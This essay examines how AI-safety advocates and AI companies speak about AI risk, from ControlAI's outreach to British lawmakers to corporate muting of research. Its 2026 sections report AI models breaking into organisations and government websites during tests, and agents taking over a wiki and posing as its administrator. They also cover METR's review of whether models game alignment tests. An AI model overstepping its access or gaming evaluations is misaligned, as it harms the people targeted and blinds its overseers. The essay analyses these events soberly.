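Soares also cited early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. This suggests that frank advocates may persuade politicians without making it safe for them to say so.

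Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill, disagreed about its lesson. In Soares's summary, the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law, while Soares thought the bill should have addressed extinction directly. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had attacked AI regulation for helping China or protecting big companies, as if AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares acknowledged that he and his friend had each seen the same events as support for their own view.

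A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares recalled advising at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate, though he allowed that hindsight might have affected his memory. If, for example, the mild bill had a 50 per cent chance of passing and would have cut the danger by 2 per cent, its expected cut was 1 per cent. A blunt bill that would have cut the danger by 20 per cent would then have been the better choice only if its chance of passing was above 5 per cent, and nobody could have estimated that chance well enough to settle the argument.

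### Amodei's account of the backlash

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI, on 26 January 2026. He wanted to "jolt people awake", but he began by telling them to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought that people should read the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

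He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He said they used language that resembled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. He thought it was already clear then that this would provoke a backlash and polarise the issue. By 2025 politicians were talking about AI's opportunities instead, although he believed real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

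The order of events fits this account, but Amodei does not name the voices or show that they caused the change. Near the end he gives another explanation, that even the simplest limits meet resistance because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. He says American policymakers also largely rejected Anthropic's proposals, which he considered cautious and sensible. If money was the main obstacle, more measured campaigners would probably have failed too. Alarmists may have made it harder for moderate proposals to get a hearing, but readers cannot tell from the essay how much they mattered.

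In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur and blaming the backlash on people being too pessimistic. The label makes it easy to dismiss people who think the risk is high, whether they are careful or sensational.

Amodei recommended limited rules until stronger evidence of danger appeared, arguing that regulation can do harm when the risks are uncertain and that extreme demands lead to backlash. It is unclear from this how much further he would go if backlash were not a concern. But he also wrote that the people who know AI best must begin by being truthful about the danger, and that he had always tried to do so and was now being more explicit.

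### How officials and the public responded

The largest body of evidence on speaking plainly to politicians comes from ControlAI, a campaign group with close ties to Leahy and Alfour. Starting in December 2024, its staff wrote to British lawmakers they did not know, met them, and told them directly about the risk of extinction. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) wrote that many policy experts had warned the staff that politicians would not be receptive to this message, and that the experts were wrong.

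lgonza and a co-author (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 signatures on the group's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, about 48 per cent signed. Only about three employees did this work in Britain. For comparison, a campaign for a climate and nature bill had gained 246 supporters in about five and a half years. Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declared this.

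These figures show that many British politicians will listen to a frank briefing without dismissing the speaker, but the statement was less demanding than the briefing. A lawmaker could sign it without saying that they personally feared extinction. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk, states that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation.

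When there were 112 signatories, a critic replying to Alfour counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them. He looked up five of the 35 and found that just one had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or had discussed subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been more sympathetic than those who did not, and ControlAI did not give a comparison group a milder briefing.

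The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May. Meanwhile, ministers, who have more control over policy than backbenchers, had held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

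The effect of candour is also hard to separate from that of better AI. Habryka thought policy began to move in 2023 because people finally ignored the advice to keep quiet, but he accepted that the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 might explain it. One of Soares's critics thought advances in AI were almost entirely responsible for politicians' new openness. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023. Jimenez, however, had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after the person mentioned existential risk.

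The public has been easier to persuade than legislators. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a poll in which 89 per cent of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI down. Neither country has passed laws to match. The respondents were not necessarily thinking about extinction, but their answers suggest that advocates who urged restraint in public statements worried too much about frightening people. The lack of legislation suggests that public worry does not reliably produce laws.

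Some advocates want a backlash. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller hoped that the public would come to see AGI research as reckless and stigmatise its researchers, funders and suppliers until the industry shut down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the public might support a pause in training larger models, but not one strict enough to dismantle chip companies such as Nvidia. Miller's hope gives companies a reason to fear frank talk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety movement deliberately excluded the public for years, favouring private discussions with researchers, executives and policymakers.

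### The advocates' own beliefs

Safety advocates who stay silent about their views can also mislead one another. Leahy and Alfour said people had often told them that most of the safety community disagreed with stopping AI. If many in the community privately wanted it to stop, newcomers who judged opinion by public statements would underestimate support for a pause, much as the sceptics did at Love Canal. Grace had noticed in 2022 that safety advocates hardly discussed slowing AI down. Without that discussion, they were unlikely to work out how to do it well.

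It is much harder to show that anyone's estimate of the danger fell as a result. Karnofsky came to favour a global pause, which he had not supported a few years earlier, even while he was publicly campaigning for a compromise. He said he changed his mind because researchers could already learn a great deal from existing AI systems, and because he could no longer rule out that slightly larger ones would be catastrophic.

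*Akash's Shortform* gives a small piece of evidence for social pressure. Akash found it much easier to criticise AI companies and the prevailing safety strategies after spending time in London and Washington, among people with fewer ties to the companies. He suspected that moving in the other direction might have changed his perspective just as much.

Wildeford's advice about weirdness points had an unintended effect on at least one reader. A commenter who had always felt odd wrote that it led her to think each strange thing she did harmed the whole movement. She lost confidence and became more afraid to do anything. People who feel this way are unlikely to tell their colleagues that a popular strategy is wrong.

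Plain speech can also distort judgment. Campaigners who repeatedly say that everyone will die may persuade themselves, as the debaters in the study by Schwardmann and colleagues did. Members of a community that calls alarming statements courageous may also find it harder to admit to a lower estimate. One of Soares's commenters, who put the danger at around 25 per cent, said he could not honestly declare that the race to superintelligence should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared the slogan to that of Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without settling what would replace it.

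## AI companies that warn about their own products

AI companies have more at stake than campaigners in what people hear about risk, because they sell the technology they warn about. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. They have reasons to sound both worried and calm to every audience they address.

| Audience | Reason to warn | Reason to reassure |
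|---|---|---|
| Customers and voters | People may trust a company that admits problems | Frightened people may boycott AI or oppose data centres |
| Lawmakers | A company that raises the alarm may get to help write the rules | Alarmed lawmakers may pass harsher rules than it wants |
| Recruits | Researchers who fear AI want colleagues who take the fear seriously | Few people want to work somewhere they think reckless |
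| Investors | A dangerous product sounds powerful, and the law requires sellers of shares to disclose serious risks | Accidents and new laws threaten profits |
| Courts | Users who ignored a clear warning have a weaker case | A company that knew of a danger and sold the product anyway looks worse |

Almost anything a company says about risk suits one of its interests, so the fact that a statement was convenient does not show that it was insincere. A prospectus that lists many dangers is especially weak evidence of fear, because American investors can sue a company for leaving out serious risks. Employees' personal statements and the findings of outsiders who are given access to the company are usually more informative.

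### Research that companies toned down

In 2020 Google introduced an extra review of its scientists' work on "sensitive topics". Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Scientists had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race or political affiliation. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services.

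One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what YouTube suggests to each viewer. A draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", according to correspondence read to Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". Google declined to comment.

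This is a clear case of muting, because the scientists had already written the risks down when the manager intervened. The motive seems to have been fear of backlash. Google wrote in internal guidance that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Three cases are few for a company that publishes so much research, but some scientists may have avoided awkward subjects because they expected such a review, and the count can't include papers they never wrote.

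In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed, because whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

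OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The public learned of this only in May 2024, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It responded to the June letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous hotline. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe.

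In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, the group that proposed responsible scaling policies. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, a company spokesman replied that its economists study benefits and also "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". Both articles rely on WIRED, whose sources included anonymous insiders, so they do not confirm each other. But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had said on the record in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

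OpenAI's economists still discussed jobs in public. At an event in April 2026, they and outside academics argued that wide use of AI does not automatically lead to immediate job losses, according to OpenAI's summary. That position is reasonable, but if unwelcome findings were harder to publish, outsiders could not tell whether the reassuring ones were typical.

An AI company can apparently talk freely about extinction and still be guarded about job losses. A study of lost jobs might give critics a figure to use against a product already on sale, whereas extinction is a possible result of the whole industry's work. Not every company is this guarded. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

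### September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 followed several accidents that summer. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, days after OpenAI disclosed that its own had hacked Hugging Face, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

On Monday 7 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the risks but were "locked in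 a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI's goals match people's), replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His figure for one decade was more than twice what the median researcher in the anonymous 2023 survey had given for a century.

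Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also responded, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, the reason may be that they have seen more evidence. But Anthropic may promote people who share its founders' fears, or repeating the company's warnings for years may have made its senior staff more alarmed. Only the first explanation would give outsiders a reason to raise their own estimate of the danger.

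That week OpenAI published a policy text by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. He called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international agreement on when development "should slow or stop". On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted governments to coordinate the leading companies, and independent evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside those companies.

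Altman said that weekend that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

### Why did they say it?

On 27 September, the Associated Press examined what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their warnings. In the story, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation. Congressional elections were approaching, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company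 had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, leaked in October, that would have overridden many state laws on AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. This attempt to influence the law fits the view that warnings help a company win a say in the rules, although a company that sincerely feared AI would also want to help write them.

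Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of extinction suited the companies because it drew attention away from surveillance, data centres and military AI that already kills people. She was accusing them of narrowing the discussion, though to the largest risk instead of the most manageable one. She is probably right that extinction is a more comfortable subject for a company than its military contracts. But she also listed the hacking incidents as neglected, even though Coxon and Marks had both cited such incidents as reasons for alarm.

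David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science advisory council, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Neither remark addresses the hacking incidents, which the companies themselves had documented. Venture capitalists invest in AI, so Sacks may benefit from scepticism as much as Amodei may from alarm.

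If frightening talk reliably attracted investors, other technology bosses would probably use it too. Zuckerberg did not, and in 2023 the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia said they were not worried. Warnings may still help a company like Anthropic, whose reputation depends on being more careful than its rivals. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was poorly suited to building that reputation. Hall (2026) remarks in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply.

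Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its beliefs than essays are. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Amodei listed such actions. Anthropic had supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological filters on its models, delayed the release of one model, and refused to sell to companies based in China. The campaigner Nathan Calvin had cited contrary evidence. Anthropic had agreed to deals for $500 billion of computing power and had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

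Both lists are compatible with a sincere fear of AI. People who think a catastrophe is likely and that they are the best people to prevent it will spend money on safeguards and also buy as much computing power as they can. The lists are harder to reconcile with the theory that the fear is only marketing, because some of the safeguards cost Anthropic sales. Amodei granted that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each of them.

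People can also sincerely misread the evidence. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the recent break-ins were generally security incidents and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He did not claim that alignment was easy or that there was nothing to fear. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable, because nobody designed the internet to withstand thousands of AI agents working together.

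### Pressure to say less

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reported that by October lawmakers and officials in both parties wanted AI executives to build their products safely and stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei complaining about his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers also disliked hearing executives predict both prosperity and doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

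Some politicians had complaints other than excessive alarm. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, thought the executives were failing to explain the value of AI to the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected that Altman wanted the world to accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. Khanna did not trust billionaires to keep people safe, so an executive who followed Moreno's advice and kept quiet about catastrophe would not address his objection.

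Still, the pressure gave companies a new reason to tone down their warnings. Smalley and the geneticists of the 1970s worried that lawmakers would overreact to news of a danger, whereas lawmakers told Amodei that the warnings themselves were the problem, while he needed their votes for the rules he wanted.

A majority of Americans already saw AI as bad for society, according to a recent poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that Curi cites. The companies' warnings may have contributed to that view, since Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read headlines about catastrophe become more worried about it. But Americans also had ordinary reasons to dislike AI, such as the fear of losing their jobs, so executives can't tell from the poll whether saying less would help.

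### When the companies disclosed their accidents

Curi found that regulators were suspicious of how Anthropic and OpenAI released bad news, often on Friday nights or weekends. Some wondered whether the companies were trying to keep it from getting attention before selling shares, while others wondered whether the companies' staff were just inexperienced in Washington.

The sharpest dispute concerned incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September but did not mention the incidents. Anthropic told officials about them on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Companies also complained that the government's process for reporting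 incidents was unclear.

Whether Amodei was hiding anything depends on what he knew in September, which Curi does not report. A company needs time to establish what its models did, and an early account may be wrong. But a company that waits until every review is complete has some control over when the reviews end.

Anthropic's explanation of its earlier hacking incidents changed considerably between July and September. In July the company described the three break-ins mainly as operational failures, because an outside partner's test setup had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. By 9 September, Hall reports, Anthropic was saying that the mistake had made the break-ins possible but that the models' own biased reasoning and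 recklessness had led them to go ahead.

In its letter to Congress, Anthropic did not hold comfortable and uncomfortable explanations to the same standard. It accepted the more comfortable one, a misconfiguration, before it had properly examined the less comfortable one. The misconfiguration explained how the models could reach real computers, but not why they then broke into them. NASA officials had reasoned similarly when they treated damage to the shuttle's seals as proof of a safety margin. Unlike them, Anthropic published a correction within weeks, and Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled the letter better.

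Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while gathering material requested by METR, an outside reviewer. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR's request thus helped uncover an accident that Anthropic had overlooked, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had been concealing it.

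OpenAI faced a similar charge over agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. On 26 May the agents began posing as one of the site's administrators. The public heard about it in early September. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months before and failed to disclose it. The word "seems" matters because the length of the delay shows only that OpenAI could have known earlier.

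### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of how dangerous its models are. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed an embarrassing lapse that a company intent on reassurance would have had good reason to leave out. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

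In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models probably could not hide strong abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. It also listed weaknesses in this case. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test.

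On 20 October METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

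That doubt matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and that a company's assessment correctly clears 81 of the 90 safe ones. If it also clears one of the dangerous models, a cleared model has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it clears seven of the ten dangerous models, the chance is about 8 per cent, only slightly below the original 10 per cent, yet the company would announce the same result.

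Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against the company's data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it removed nothing, and they said its comments had not changed their conclusions. They read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best evidence of a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of risk. It concerns one set of safeguards, and Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons, but readers of the public version would still have been too confident in the monitoring.

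Anthropic announced wider access for METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see much of what employees see and report their conclusions.

METR used this access for two reports on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

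METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible for a study of how to do AI research faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms. Readers still have to take its judgment largely on trust, and METR wrote that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

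Some of the disagreement about risk comes from the difficulty of measuring it, not from a lack of candour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

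### A low risk now and a high risk later

Anthropic's rating of "low" and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent can both be right because they cover different periods. The company was assessing models that existed in July 2026, while Hubinger was considering everything the industry might build in ten years.

The scope of the rating is still a problem for anyone who reads the rating alone. METR thought that current models were safe mainly because they were weak. If that is right, the rating is less reassuring with each more capable model, and both companies were building such models. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

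The timing of Amodei's September essay is consistent with an honest change of mind. His January essay had recommended limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, and the July incidents were such evidence. But Anthropic had also filed to sell shares in June, and Coxon had resigned only five days before the September essay, so timing alone cannot rule out other motives.

Altman's record is harder to explain. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an interview in late 2023, after OpenAI had become a large business, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". In a September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI, the only harm he specified was disruption to jobs. In the meantime, nobody had worked out how to control a superintelligent machine. Altman may have found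 the good behaviour of chatbots reassuring, played down his fears to avoid alarming customers and investors, or come to believe a calmer view by repeating it. No private messages from those years have come out that would help decide between these explanations.

There is little sign that Anthropic's reassurances made its staff less afraid. Hubinger and Marks expressed more worry than appears in the company's official documents. Drift is more likely in another belief Coxon described, that Anthropic must stay ahead because its rivals would be less careful. The belief is convenient for people paid to build AI, and colleagues who doubt it tend to leave, as Coxon did. Amodei says Anthropic has held a version of it for many years, so it did not begin with the share sale. He also says he has repeatedly learned from experience that a leading company has far more influence on the industry's standards.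 But nobody can observe what the industry would have done if Anthropic had stayed behind, so the belief is very hard to correct if it is wrong.
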